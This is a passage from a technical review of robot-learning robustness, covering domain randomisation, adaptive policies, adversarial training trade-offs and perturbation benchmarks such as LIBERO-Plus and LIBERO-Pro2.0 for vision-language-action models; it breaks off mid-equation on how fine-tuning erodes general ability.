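*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of width as a balance between how widely a policy generalises and how well it performs. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), too much variation can reduce precision in tasks that need fast, accurate movement, and unrealistic combinations of values can lead a policy to learn the wrong behaviour.

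In an experiment at the AI company OpenAI, however, the widest ranges did best. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) first trained a five-fingered hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another, a simpler task than solving the cube. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, starts from a single simulated setting. It widens a range when the policy does well at the edge of that range and narrows it when the policy does badly there. The table shows the average number of successes in a row, capped at 50. The widths are calculated from the paper's entropy figures, which average the logarithm of each range's width. The figure for hand-picked ranges is an upper bound, so the true ratios may be larger.

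| Ranges | Typical width (hand-picked = 1) | Training time | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | 1 | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 0.6 | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 1.2 | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 1.6 | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, largest | 2.1 | Much longer, with more computing power | 46.7 | 32.0 |

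The fairest comparison is between the policies trained with hand-picked and large automatic ranges, because they had the same network and training time. They performed about equally well in simulation, but on the real hand the policy with wider ranges had five times as many successes. In the other rows, policies with wider ranges also trained longer, so we can't separate the effects of the two. Each figure for the real hand is an average of only ten trials.

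Part of the penalty for wide ranges seems to come from the difficulty of training rather than from caution. Akkaya and colleagues found that new policies took longer to train with wider fixed ranges, and that widening the ranges gradually was faster than any fixed setting. This may help explain why they saw no penalty for width when their automatic method widened the ranges step by step.

Developers still use domain randomisation in 2025 and 2026, but some now introduce it in stages. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes a multiplier, initially zero, that scales all the randomisation ranges. It increases by 0.01 whenever the robot finishes an attempt without falling and with a speed error below 0.4 m/s, and otherwise decreases by 0.01. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid learns human-like movement on flat ground for the first half of its training and moves to rough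 terrain only afterwards, because its developers wanted to protect the movement style.

Some randomisation makes little difference. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), varying the gains of the motor controllers had no clear benefit, and policies trained with and without randomisation performed about equally well in simulation. The simulation result is weak evidence, because models with similar scores in simulation can perform very differently in the real world. When OpenAI trained the hand's vision model without randomisation, the model misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With randomisation, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in reality.

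*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the important quantities as accurately as practical and randomising only what remains uncertain. This makes sense for a robot arm bolted to a bench, but it is less helpful for a household robot because developers can weigh the robot itself but can't weigh in advance everything it will carry.

### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

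The harder task was to solve a Rubik's cube with one hand. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube. The policy used an LSTM, a type of neural network with memory, and trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The 43-step test sequence consisted of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube.

The best policy averaged 26.8 steps over ten trials and completed the sequence in two of them. A policy trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 1.8 steps and never got halfway, but it had two weeks of training, while the best policy had months. A policy trained with automatic randomisation for the same two weeks averaged only 3.8 steps. The best policy also relied on sensors inside the cube to measure the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, it averaged 12.8 steps and never completed the sequence.

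This comparison doesn't test an adaptive policy against a purely robust one, because the policy with hand-picked ranges also had a memory. Akkaya and colleagues found better evidence of adaptation in simulation, where they had the hand flip the cube 50 times and interfered after the 10th and 30th flips. Without interference, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the policy's memory, the next flip took longer and the hand then sped up again. Since nothing outside the policy had changed, the memory must have held something useful about the conditions.

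Changing the physics instead slowed the hand in the same way and also made it fail more often, perhaps because the information in its memory no longer matched the conditions. Locking a random joint caused a jump in failures that gradually shrank as the hand adapted. But the hand never did quite as well as one whose joint had been locked from the start, and neither matched an undamaged hand.

The researchers also put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a plush giraffe. The training had included none of these, but the hand still completed several moves each time. These were the most novel situations in the study, but the researchers did not measure success rates for them.

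### Rapid Motor Adaptation

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) compared an adaptive policy with a robust one. Its method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, trains a four-legged robot in two stages. In the first, the simulator provides 17 true values, including the payload, the friction, the strength of each motor and the height of the ground. A network compresses these into eight numbers, and the policy learns to walk using them.

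A real robot has no access to the true values, so in the second stage another network learns to predict the eight numbers from the last half second of the robot's movements and commands. This is possible because a leg that slips or carries a load doesn't move exactly as the policy commanded. On the real robot, the second network updates its estimate ten times a second and the policy chooses movements a hundred times a second. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

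In simulation, the adaptive policy succeeded in 73.5% of attempts. A robust policy, trained on the same ranges without the eight numbers, succeeded in 62.4%, and a policy given the true conditions succeeded in 76.2%. Estimating the conditions closed about 80% of the gap between the robust policy and the policy given the true conditions. Each figure averages three training runs with 1,000 attempts each, so this is fairly strong evidence that adaptation helps.

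How the robot estimates conditions matters, though. A version that tried to predict the physical values instead of the eight numbers succeeded in only 56.5% of attempts, less than the robust policy. A robot may therefore do better to ignore the conditions than to estimate them badly.

The test conditions were only slightly wider than the training conditions. Maximum friction was 4.5 in training and 6.0 in testing, and maximum payload was 6 kg in training and 7 kg in testing. If the simulator drew all six listed quantities uniformly and independently, about nine in ten test draws contained at least one value outside its training range, but no value was outside by more than about a third of the training limit. The simulated result therefore mostly shows how the robot handles combinations of conditions at or just beyond the limits of the training ranges.

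The outdoor trials included stairs, vegetation and sinking ground, none of which appeared in training. The robot walked through sand, mud and tall grass without a failure, got down a set of trail stairs in 70% of trials and crossed a pile of pebbles in 80%. It also carried a 12 kg load, equal to its own weight and twice the heaviest load used in training, with a high success rate. To avoid damaging the robot, the researchers did not test the robust policy on it. Indoors they compared their method with the manufacturer's controller and with their own policy after switching off the estimates, typically over five trials. Switching off an input that a policy has learned to rely on puts it at a greater disadvantage than training it without that input. The physical trials therefore show that the whole system coped with unfamiliar ground, but the evidence that the adaptive policy outperforms the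 robust one comes from simulation.

### Learning after deployment

A policy with fixed weights can only choose among behaviours it learned in training. Further training can add new ones, but the robot may damage something while experimenting or forget what it already knew. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to limit both risks on an industrial robot arm.

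The researchers first trained a policy in simulation with wide ranges. It learned to maximise a reward for reaching a target while keeping a separate cost, for hitting joint limits or colliding, below a threshold. If the expected cost is well above the threshold, each update to the policy only reduces the cost. If it is well below, each update only increases the reward. In between, the algorithm combines the two kinds of update and removes the parts of each that would work against the other. When training moved to the real arm, they lowered the threshold to a tenth of its earlier value.

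To limit forgetting, they added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = (λ/2) × sum over i of Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ is one of the policy's weights, wᵢ* is its value at the end of the simulated training, and Fᵢ measures how strongly that weight affected the policy's actions in simulation. The penalty for changing a weight increases with Fᵢ. The constant λ sets the balance between retaining what the policy learned in simulation and adapting. The penalty also discourages the slow parameter drift that destabilised early adaptive controllers, but doesn't impose a hard limit on it.

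In the main experiment, the arm trained on one of four targets at a time, and the researchers removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the safety objective, the arm learned to speed up, overshot the target and hit its joint limits. With the safety objective but no penalty for forgetting, it adapted quickly to the current target but got worse at the others. Only the full method beat the original policy across all four targets, but it adapted more slowly and sometimes kept the cost down by approaching a target slowly or staying away from it.

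On a second task, grasping a 5 cm box, the real arm's success rate rose from 20% to 60% after 100 practice attempts of up to 20 seconds each. These figures are averages over only five training runs, and the arm practised with the box in a single position. The researchers compared the full method only with no adaptation, so the grasping result can't show whether the safeguards helped.

Josifovski and colleagues assume that any change in the real system stays within the ranges used in simulation. Their method cannot detect changes outside those ranges, though they plan to add this ability. For now, the method mainly lets a robot specialise within the conditions its developers simulated, which is useful when a gripper wears down but may not be when the robot's owner buys an unfamiliar appliance.

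### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a policy for the worst small change to its input instead of a random one. For each training picture x with correct answer y, the algorithm searches for the small change δ that causes the largest error, and then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce that error:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of error(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The limit ε is the most that any colour value in the picture may change. This is a worst-case design, and in the experiments on robots it made performance much worse in ordinary conditions.

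Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, built a wheeled robot that follows its operator and starts and stops in response to gestures. Across seven test scenarios, the gesture network made 2 consequential mistakes with ordinary training, 2 with adversarial training at ε = 1, and 18 at ε = 2. Here ε is the largest colour change allowed in the training images, on a scale of 256 steps, and a person can't see a change of two steps.

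For the network that steers the robot, they used a related method that guarantees the robot never drives forward when its laser scanner detects an object within 20 cm. With ordinary training, the robot completed all seven test scenarios, even though an attacker could have made it drive into a large object 10 cm away. With increasingly strict versions of the guarantee, it completed five, four and none. The strictest network got only 57% of its training examples right, so it had failed to learn the task. The two networks with milder guarantees are better evidence of a trade-off, because they fitted their training examples almost perfectly and still did worse in the test scenarios.

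The following year, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* to find out whether newer methods reduced the tradeoff. In one experiment, networks learned to steer a simulated car from camera images recorded in summer and winter. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 test drives in those seasons without leaving the road, but none with strong adversarial training drove safely. Adversarial training also made every type of network worse in autumn and at night, which were not in the training data. In this experiment, robustness to a kind of change chosen in advance came with poorer performance in unfamiliar conditions. The experiment changed the camera images and not the car's grip or brakes, so it provides little evidence about changed physics.

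The gesture results were more encouraging. Adversarial training with ε = 8 lowered a standard image network's accuracy on new pictures from 93.5% to 51.8%. But the largest network, a vision transformer trained with a newer method that also disturbs the network's weights, reached 88.9% on new pictures and 89.7% under attack, compared with 85.9% and 20.8% with ordinary training. Lechner and colleagues still concluded that the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness, partly because a much smaller network with ordinary training reached 94.1% on new pictures. That is a fair reason not to use adversarial training on this robot. However, the loss shrank from about 42 percentage points to about 5, which suggests that much of it came from the choice of network and training method.

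### Changes of a kind the training did not vary

In most of these simulated tests, the "new" conditions are new values of quantities that the researchers had already chosen to vary. The comparisons are easier to interpret because the researchers know exactly what changed and by how much. However, the tests mostly cover conditions only slightly beyond those the researchers anticipated, and the robot's task stays the same. A few studies have deliberately tested other kinds of change.

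Exarchos, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Transfer via Kinematic Domain Randomization and Adaptation*, trained a simulated four-legged robot in three ways: without randomisation, with varied physical properties such as mass and friction, and with varied leg lengths. They then tested it with faults and floors that none of the training had included, giving higher scores for faster, smoother walking.

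| Test | No randomisation | Varied physical properties | Varied leg lengths | Leg lengths as a setting, 30 trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 9,458 | 8,346 | 9,141 | not reported |
| One front leg at half power | 597 | 8,010 | 7,463 | 7,768 |
| Motors weaken at speed | 4,980 | 5,635 | 5,112 | 5,572 |
| Joints misaligned | 79 | 220 | 5,401 | 7,277 |
| Elastic floor | 1,636 | 1,122 | 5,795 | 8,250 |
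| Soft floor | 1,368 | 508 | 7,305 | 7,375 |

Varying physical properties during training lowered the robot's score in ordinary conditions by 12%. It helped greatly with the weak leg, which is a similar kind of change, but hardly at all with misaligned joints, and on the two unusual floors the robot scored lower than it did without randomisation. Varying leg lengths lowered the ordinary score by only 3% and prepared the robot better for unexpected conditions, helping in every test. Exarchos and colleagues suspect that this is because leg length affects almost every force on the robot, so varying it exposes the policy to a wider range of movements, but they did not test this explanation. Each score is the best of three training runs, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

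The last column adds adaptation. The policy takes leg lengths as an input, and the researchers try different values on the new floor until the robot walks well. The robot's actual legs stay the same, but changing the input changes its style of walking. Thirty trial runs were enough to find a good value.

Yu and colleagues had introduced this kind of search two years earlier. They trained a one-legged hopping robot in one physics simulator and moved it to another that calculates contact with the ground differently. A robust policy transferred poorly, and so did an adaptive policy that used its last ten observations, even after extra training in the new simulator. Searching for the best setting worked with the same amount of new experience, provided that the original training had varied at least five physical quantities. When it had varied only two, every method failed. Yu and colleagues write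 that an adaptive policy can fail in such a case because its estimate may be wrong when the observations are unfamiliar, and because even a correct estimate may lead to an action that doesn't suit the new situation.

A real robot may fall during each trial run, so Cha and colleagues try to prepare it in advance. They show mathematically that varying any of a simulator's physical settings has the same effect as adding extra force at the robot's joints, and that the simulator's equations limit which forces these changes can produce. They therefore add forces directly. At the start of each attempt, they create a small neural network with random weights, which determines the forces on the joints from the robot's posture and movement. This can imitate effects that many simulators leave out, such as complicated friction inside a gearbox. In their tests, both in simulation and in reality, a 100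 kg humanoid coped better with unfamiliar physical conditions when trained this way than when trained with existing methods.

OpenAI had already used random networks similarly for its robot hand in 2019, alongside ordinary randomisation. The approach replaces a list of physical quantities with a much broader family of forces, but the developers still choose the maximum force and what it can depend on. It can prepare a robot for a stiff joint that nobody anticipated, but it can't teach the robot to take another route when it sees a wet floor sign.

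## Benchmarks that perturb household manipulation tasks

Besides changes in friction and load, a robot arm in a kitchen may have to cope with a moved mug, a knocked camera or an oddly worded request. Researchers study such changes with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually simulated, on which any developer can test a policy and compare its score with others.

### From LIBERO to its perturbed versions

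*LIBERO* (2023) introduced the benchmark that VLA developers use most. It was designed to study how a robot learns one task after another. A simulated arm receives an instruction such as "put both moka pots on the stove", and a program checks whether the pots end up there. Developers usually test on four suites of ten tasks each, with 50 attempts per task. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best open models now succeed in 93% to 98% of attempts.

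These scores are less impressive than they look, because a policy can score well by repeating what it learned in almost identical conditions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test task has the same instruction, objects, scene and success check as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by too little for a viewer to notice.

Researchers perturb a household manipulation task by changing something, such as the lighting, while keeping the goal. They check that the task is still possible, then run the same policy on the original and changed versions. Zhou and colleagues varied the objects' appearance and starting positions, the wording of the instruction and the surroundings. They also changed some of the tasks, which creates a novel situation rather than a perturbation. They tested three vision-language-action models (VLAs) that scored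 above 90% on the standard tasks. When the objects' starting positions or the task changed, success rates often fell to 0%, though Physical Intelligence's π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one suite with changed positions.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also published in October 2025, provides a much larger set of 10,030 perturbed tasks. It covers seven kinds of change: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used VLA, succeeded in 97.1% of standard tasks and 93.3% of those with new backgrounds. Its success rate fell to 56.4% when the camera viewpoint changed and 31.9% when the arm started in a different pose.

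Fei and colleagues sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels by how often four existing models succeeded, so the levels reflect what was hard for those models. Later models seem to find the same levels harder. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026), which was trained only on the original LIBERO tasks, had a success rate of 80.4% at the easiest level and 53.3% at the hardest.

### Nominal success, perturbed success and the drop

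Nominal success is the success rate on the unchanged tasks, and perturbed success is the average rate on the changed ones. The drop is nominal success minus perturbed success, in percentage points.

A small drop in success doesn't always mean that a policy is robust, because a policy with low nominal success can't drop as far. In one set of tests from *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the VLA π0 had the smallest drop of 17 policies, 25.1 percentage points, but it fell from 63.8% to 38.6%, so it kept only about 60% of its nominal success. Another VLA, MolmoAct2, dropped 26.0 points, from 97.2% to 71.2%, and kept 73%.

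A model's nominal success rate also varies between tests. Fei and colleagues measured 94.2% for π0, about 30 points more than in the LIBERO-Pro2.0 test, which used only eight of the forty tasks. Readers therefore need to compare a model's score under perturbation with its nominal score from the same benchmark.

### Changes before and during a task

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus change the scene before the robot starts. LIBERO-Pro2.0, released in October 2026, has 22 such static shifts and adds 20 runtime shifts, which happen while the robot is working. A static shift may change the camera angle or the table's texture. A runtime shift may move the target as the gripper approaches or make the arm drop what it is carrying. None of the shifts changes mass, friction or stiffness, so the benchmark complements the experiments on changed physics.

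Its developers reserved two tasks from each suite for testing, which gave 335 valid combinations of task and shift. They watched videos of every combination over six rounds of review and corrected or removed those that didn't work. They then tested 17 policies, including some world-action models, which predict future camera images as well as movements. The table shows eight of the 17 policies, with drops calculated from unrounded figures.

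| Policy | Nominal success | Static shifts | Drop | Runtime shifts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA (world-action) | 98.5% | 68.7% | 29.7 | 81.8% | 16.7 |
| FastWAM (world-action) | 97.8% | 55.9% | 41.8 | 70.1% | 27.6 |
| Cosmos Policy (world-action) | 97.5% | 70.8% | 26.7 | 72.2% | 25.3 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 76.9% | 20.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 38.2 | 64.6% | 32.5 |
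| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 26.6 | 73.8% | 19.5 |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 30.7 | 36.4% | 28.2 |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 25.1 | 35.3% | 28.4 |

The success rates of all 17 policies fell by 25 to 42 points under static shifts and by 17 to 33 points under runtime shifts. Success on the unchanged tasks was a poor predictor of how the policies ranked under shifts. For example, FastWAM beat π0.5 by 4.5 points on the unchanged tasks but did worse under both kinds of shift.

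The perturbed rankings are fragile too, because they depend on which shifts are included. One static shift changes the timing of the robot's control, for example by adding a fixed delay. Under this shift, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded 5% of the time or less, while LingBot-VA succeeded 86.7% of the time. Without this shift, π0.5's average rises to 69.9% and LingBot-VA's falls to 67.9%, which reverses their order. The average also weights every type of shift about equally, although a real kitchen has dim light every evening and may never have a control delay.

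Static tests can't replace runtime tests. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the object's destination was moved before the task began, but only 29.2% when the destination moved after the robot had picked up the object. The order reversed for camera changes, with 6.3% success under a fixed change of viewpoint and 60.8% under a change during the task. Some of the runtime camera changes are only temporary shakes, which may explain the difference.

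Another test briefly froze the camera images of five policies just before a disturbance began, to check whether the policies use what they see afterward. When the arm dropped its object, π0.5 succeeded 65.3% of the time with live images and 19.4% with frozen ones, so the new images helped it find the object again. When an obstacle appeared in the arm's path, four of the five policies did better with frozen images. π0.5 succeeded 21.1% of the time with live images and 41.3% with frozen ones, and Cosmos Policy succeeded 9.0% and 50.0% of the time. The unfamiliar view may have disrupted these four policies more than the obstacle itself did.

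### Pausing, retrying and resetting

The developers also tried three simple responses to a runtime shift on the same five policies. Pausing raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of them but lowered it by 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT. Moving the arm back to its earlier pose changed average success by at most 2.5 points for those four but lowered it by 32 points for OpenVLA-OFT. Retrying, which here meant replaying the movements from an undisturbed run, lowered average success by 17 to 41 points for all five.

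The average for retrying combines two very different results. When only the camera, the lighting or the wording had changed, the replayed movements succeeded about 99% of the time for π0.5, because the objects were still where they had been in the recording. The movements almost never worked when the target had moved or the arm had dropped it. Retrying could therefore be useful to a robot that can tell whether anything has moved.

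The benefit of pausing seems too large, though it appears to support the rule, suggested by Marron and colleagues, that a machine should slow down when it can't understand what is happening. After a pause, π0.5 scored exactly 93.1% under ten different disturbances, almost the same as its nominal 93.3%. Even when the target had moved, which a pause should not undo, its success rate rose from 50.4% to 93.8%. This is hard to explain unless the pause somehow weakened or removed the disturbance. A mug that has moved will still be in its new place after a household robot waits for a minute, so we should expect pausing to help less in practice.

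### Combined perturbations

Real disturbances often arrive together. If two perturbations cause failures independently, we can estimate the success rate under both from the rates under each:

expected success under both = (success under the first × success under the second) / nominal success

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of perturbations, with 2,000 attempts for each condition. The success rate under both perturbations was consistently lower than it would be if the two caused failures independently.

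LIBERO-Pro2.0 contains much more extreme cases. One static shift changes the shape and position of an opening that the object has to fit through, and another changes an object's colour or surface. π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time with the first shift alone and 92.5% with the second alone. The formula therefore predicts about 69% for the two together, but π0.5 succeeded only 12.5% of the time. All five policies scored 9% to 13% on this combination and on two others, although they scored roughly 70% to 99% on each of the shifts alone.

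This may not measure only the policies. All three combinations include the changed opening, and their scores are close to 12.5%, which a policy would get by always succeeding at one of the eight test tasks and always failing at the other seven. A fault in the setup of the combined scenes for particular tasks could explain this. The six rounds of review covered the single shifts.

Some other combinations produced surprisingly high success rates. π0.5 succeeded 19.8% of the time when an object blocked the place where it had to put things, but 73.8% of the time when one of the arm's joints was also suddenly displaced. A second disturbance shouldn't help this much, so the combined scenes probably differ from the single ones in other ways. The policies still scored 75% to 87% when a recoloured object, a new table texture and changed lighting were combined. Results from both benchmarks support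 testing combinations separately, but the individual tasks behind the drop to 12.5% need checking before anyone draws conclusions from it.

### Clutter in the robot's path

None of the scores so far would show whether a policy knocked a glass off the counter while completing a task. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a benchmark that counts such accidents. It has 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in four simulated rooms: two kitchens, a study and an office. The cluttered version of each task has 6 to 15 obstacles in the space the arms would normally move through. The benchmark records a collision if the robot shifts any other object by more than 1 cm, tilts it noticeably, or presses on furniture with more than 10 newtons of sustained force.

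The best of three VLAs, π0.5, completed 70% of the tasks in clean scenes and 61% in cluttered ones. It completed 66% and 48% without a collision. Clutter lowered the other two models' success rates, whether or not they collided, by 10 and 13 percentage points. Clutter was a known perturbation for all three models, because half of their training demonstrations contained it at the same densities as the tests. The first six obstacles caused most of the decline, and adding more made little difference.

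The benchmark's other perturbations lowered success by only about 2 points on average. Changes to the images raised success slightly, while rewording the instruction lowered it by 6 to 8 points. These losses are far smaller than in LIBERO-Pro2.0, but that doesn't show that the policies were more robust, because the image changes were limited to slight blur, different lighting and shifts of up to five pixels, with no new camera viewpoints.

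Li and colleagues also retrained π0.5 on different mixtures of demonstrations and tested it on 12 of the tasks.

| Training demonstrations | Success in clean scenes | Success in clutter | Success in clutter without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 clean | 71.2% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| 8,000 cluttered | 66.7% | 55.4% | 38.3% |
| 4,000 of each | 77.9% | 50.2% | 36.0% |
| 8,000 of each | 78.7% | 51.3% | 33.7% |

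They see a trade-off between broad performance and specialisation for clutter, since the policy trained only on clutter did best in clutter and worst in clean scenes. But each figure comes from about 240 attempts, so a five-point gap could be chance. The clearest result is that the policy trained only in clean scenes succeeded less than half as often in clutter as the others did. There is no sign that preparing for clutter harmed performance in clean scenes, since the policy with 4,000 demonstrations of each kind did at least as well there as the one with 8,000 clean demonstrations.

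### Whether trained robustness carries over

Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied conditions and used them to fine-tune OpenVLA-OFT. The fine-tuned model, OpenVLA-OFT+, scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 67.9% for OpenVLA-OFT_m, which was trained on all four standard suites without these demonstrations. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success with a different starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

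The advantage disappeared on LIBERO-Pro2.0, whose perturbations come from a different list. OpenVLA-OFT+ and OpenVLA-OFT_m scored 59.2% and 59.3% under static shifts, and 63.8% and 64.3% under runtime shifts. Both lists include changes to the camera, lighting and starting pose, so the extra training didn't reliably help even with changes of the same general kind.

Cui and colleagues' benchmark changes only the robot's own equipment, for example by twisting a camera mount, wearing down the gripper pads or miscalibrating the arm. They found that extra training on altered images helped with only some of these changes. When the main camera pointed in a different direction, the policy with extra training succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 70.1% for ordinary OpenVLA-OFT. When the camera moved to a new position, the figures were 78.7% and 59.0%. The policy with extra training also did about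 5 points better with a different lens, but the two policies were within 2 points of each other on the other eight kinds of change. Training on altered images couldn't prepare the policy for a fault that leaves the images unchanged, such as a motor that moves the arm too far.

The two benchmarks give conflicting results on camera changes, possibly because of which cameras they move. LIBERO-Plus moves the fixed camera that views the whole scene. Cui and colleagues found a benefit in tests that moved this camera, but none when they moved the camera on the robot's wrist. LIBERO-Pro2.0 shifts different cameras in different tasks and can disturb the calibration between them. If this is the explanation, the policy learned to handle new positions of a particular camera, but nothing more general about viewpoints.

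A policy's output format can affect its robustness more than extra training does. Most of the policies that Cui and colleagues tested output a small movement relative to the arm's current position, so errors from a miscalibrated arm can add up. X-VLA outputs the position that the hand should reach, which lets the robot keep correcting itself. Without any training on miscalibration, it succeeded 96.8% of the time with a miscalibrated arm, compared with 97.6% under normal conditions.

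None of this extra robustness reduced success much in ordinary conditions. On LIBERO-Pro2.0, OpenVLA-OFT+ had a nominal success rate of 92.1%, compared with 92.5% for OpenVLA-OFT_m. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adding a component that predicts future scenes to an otherwise similar policy raised success from 96.7% to 97.9% on LIBERO and from 71.8% to 76.2% on LIBERO-Plus. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, though only 60.9% with a moved camera. By contrast, the adversarial training of Lechner and colleagues made robots much worse at their ordinary tasks. The weakness of training on a list of perturbations seems to be that it helps little with changes outside the list.

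A final experiment in LIBERO-Pro2.0 tested whether robustness carries over from one task to another. LIBERO-Pro2.0 fine-tuned π0.5 on 800 demonstrations without perturbations and 800 that covered five kinds of perturbation, then tested it under the same five kinds on tasks left out of the fine-tuning.

| Kind of change | π0.5 before | π0.5 after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% | 76.5 |
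| Robot's pose | 78.7% | 91.7% | 12.9 |
| Camera calibration | 8.1% | 20.8% | 12.7 |
| Target's position | 61.9% | 68.8% | 6.9 |
| Position of the receiving object | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.1 |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% | 22.2 |

Path obstacles account for most of the gain, and without them the average improvement is under 9 points. The developers suggest that robustness carries over better when the task's constraints stay the same than when the robot has to relearn how its camera view relates to its movements. This is plausible, since going around an obstacle is a similar movement whether the robot is carrying soup or a bowl. The experiment shows transfer between tasks under the same kinds of change, so it provides little evidence about unlisted kinds of change.

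### Whether models memorise scenes

Zhou and colleagues concluded that high LIBERO scores largely reflect memorisation. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the model still reached to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, it still picked up the salad dressing. Fei and colleagues similarly found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one suite with a blank instruction as with the real one. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, it still tended to reach for the soup.

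Moving to the usual place when an object is missing or an instruction is nonsense is weak evidence of memorisation, though. A policy trained without demonstrations of refusing a task still has to produce some movement, and the usual place is a reasonable target. If each training scene is paired with only one instruction, the policy can also learn the tasks without using the instructions.

Moving an object is a better test because the robot can see the new position. Zhou and colleagues found that the arm often went to the old position anyway. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the object had moved by more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 had some success up to about 0.4.

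Even so, the policies must be using their cameras rather than simply replaying a recording. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero. A pure replay would have been unaffected, and the retry experiment in LIBERO-Pro2.0 shows that it would usually have worked. The policies may still rely on familiar features of the scene to decide where to reach. LIBERO-Pro2.0, which comes from some of the same researchers as LIBERO-PRO, repeats the observations about missing objects and meaningless instructions but is more cautious about the cause, saying that these observations don't by themselves establish memorisation.

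Later results also suggest that memorisation is not a general property of VLAs. OpenVLA scored 15.6% on LIBERO-Plus, but *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 78.4% for a model trained only on the standard tasks, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a model that also had no extra training. When the target started in a new position, OpenVLA succeeded 9% of the time and π0.5 73%, averaged across the four suites of LIBERO-Pro2.0.

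Whether a policy follows instructions may depend on whether it needs them during training. RoboPRO sets twenty tasks in each room, so a policy can't tell what to do from the scene alone. Rewording the instruction hurt performance more than unfamiliar objects did, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the policies were following the text. Several VLAs relied too heavily on familiar positions, but the newer scores suggest that better models and training can reduce this reliance.

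### When a published list becomes a known list

A score on a perturbation benchmark can reflect zero-shot adaptability to fairly mild changes if the policy trained only on the standard tasks, or robustness if it trained on similar perturbations. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) reports a model that scored 91.8% on LIBERO-Plus after training that included additional varied demonstrations. We can't rank it directly against a model that scored 80% without such demonstrations.

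The LIBERO-Plus leaderboard accounts for training on the benchmark's data by listing models that did so separately, as *Leap-VLA* explains. This helps, but once the list of perturbations is public, it can also influence models that never trained on them. Developers can try several designs, keep the one with the best score and truthfully report that it never trained on the perturbed tasks, even though the benchmark influenced its design. The pressure to do this grows as more kinds of system use the same tests, including the reasoning models in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026).

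LIBERO-Pro2.0 keeps eight tasks for testing and releases perturbed demonstrations of the other 32. This helps prevent policies from memorizing solutions to the perturbed test tasks, but it does less to keep the test unfamiliar, because the released demonstrations cover the same types of shift and the compared policies may already have trained on the standard versions of the test tasks. A stronger test of adaptability would hold back whole types of shift and replace them after each round of results.

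Developers can already partly test how a policy handles novel situations by using a list of perturbations that someone else wrote, as the comparison of OpenVLA-OFT+ across three benchmarks did. This doesn't replace testing in a home, because almost all of these perturbations leave the goal unchanged and every attempt takes place in a simulator. A robot that passes them all may be good at finding a moved mug in dim light but still be unable to start an unfamiliar dishwasher.

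## Experiments comparing specialised and general robot models

Several experiments compare specialised and general robot models on known and new tasks. In some, making a robot more reliable at known tasks appears to make it less able to attempt new ones. If that trade-off is real, a developer has to choose between a robot that folds shirts well and one that can try an unfamiliar dishwasher. But few of the experiments change only one thing at a time, so the results may have other causes.

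### How fine-tuning can erode general ability

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on one task also changes how it does the others. Let L_known be its error on the fine-tuning data and L_other its error on everything else. A small training step moves the weights against the gradient of L_known, which is the direction in which that error rises fastest. To a first approximation, the other error then changes by

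change in L_other ≈ −η (∇L_known · ∇L_other)

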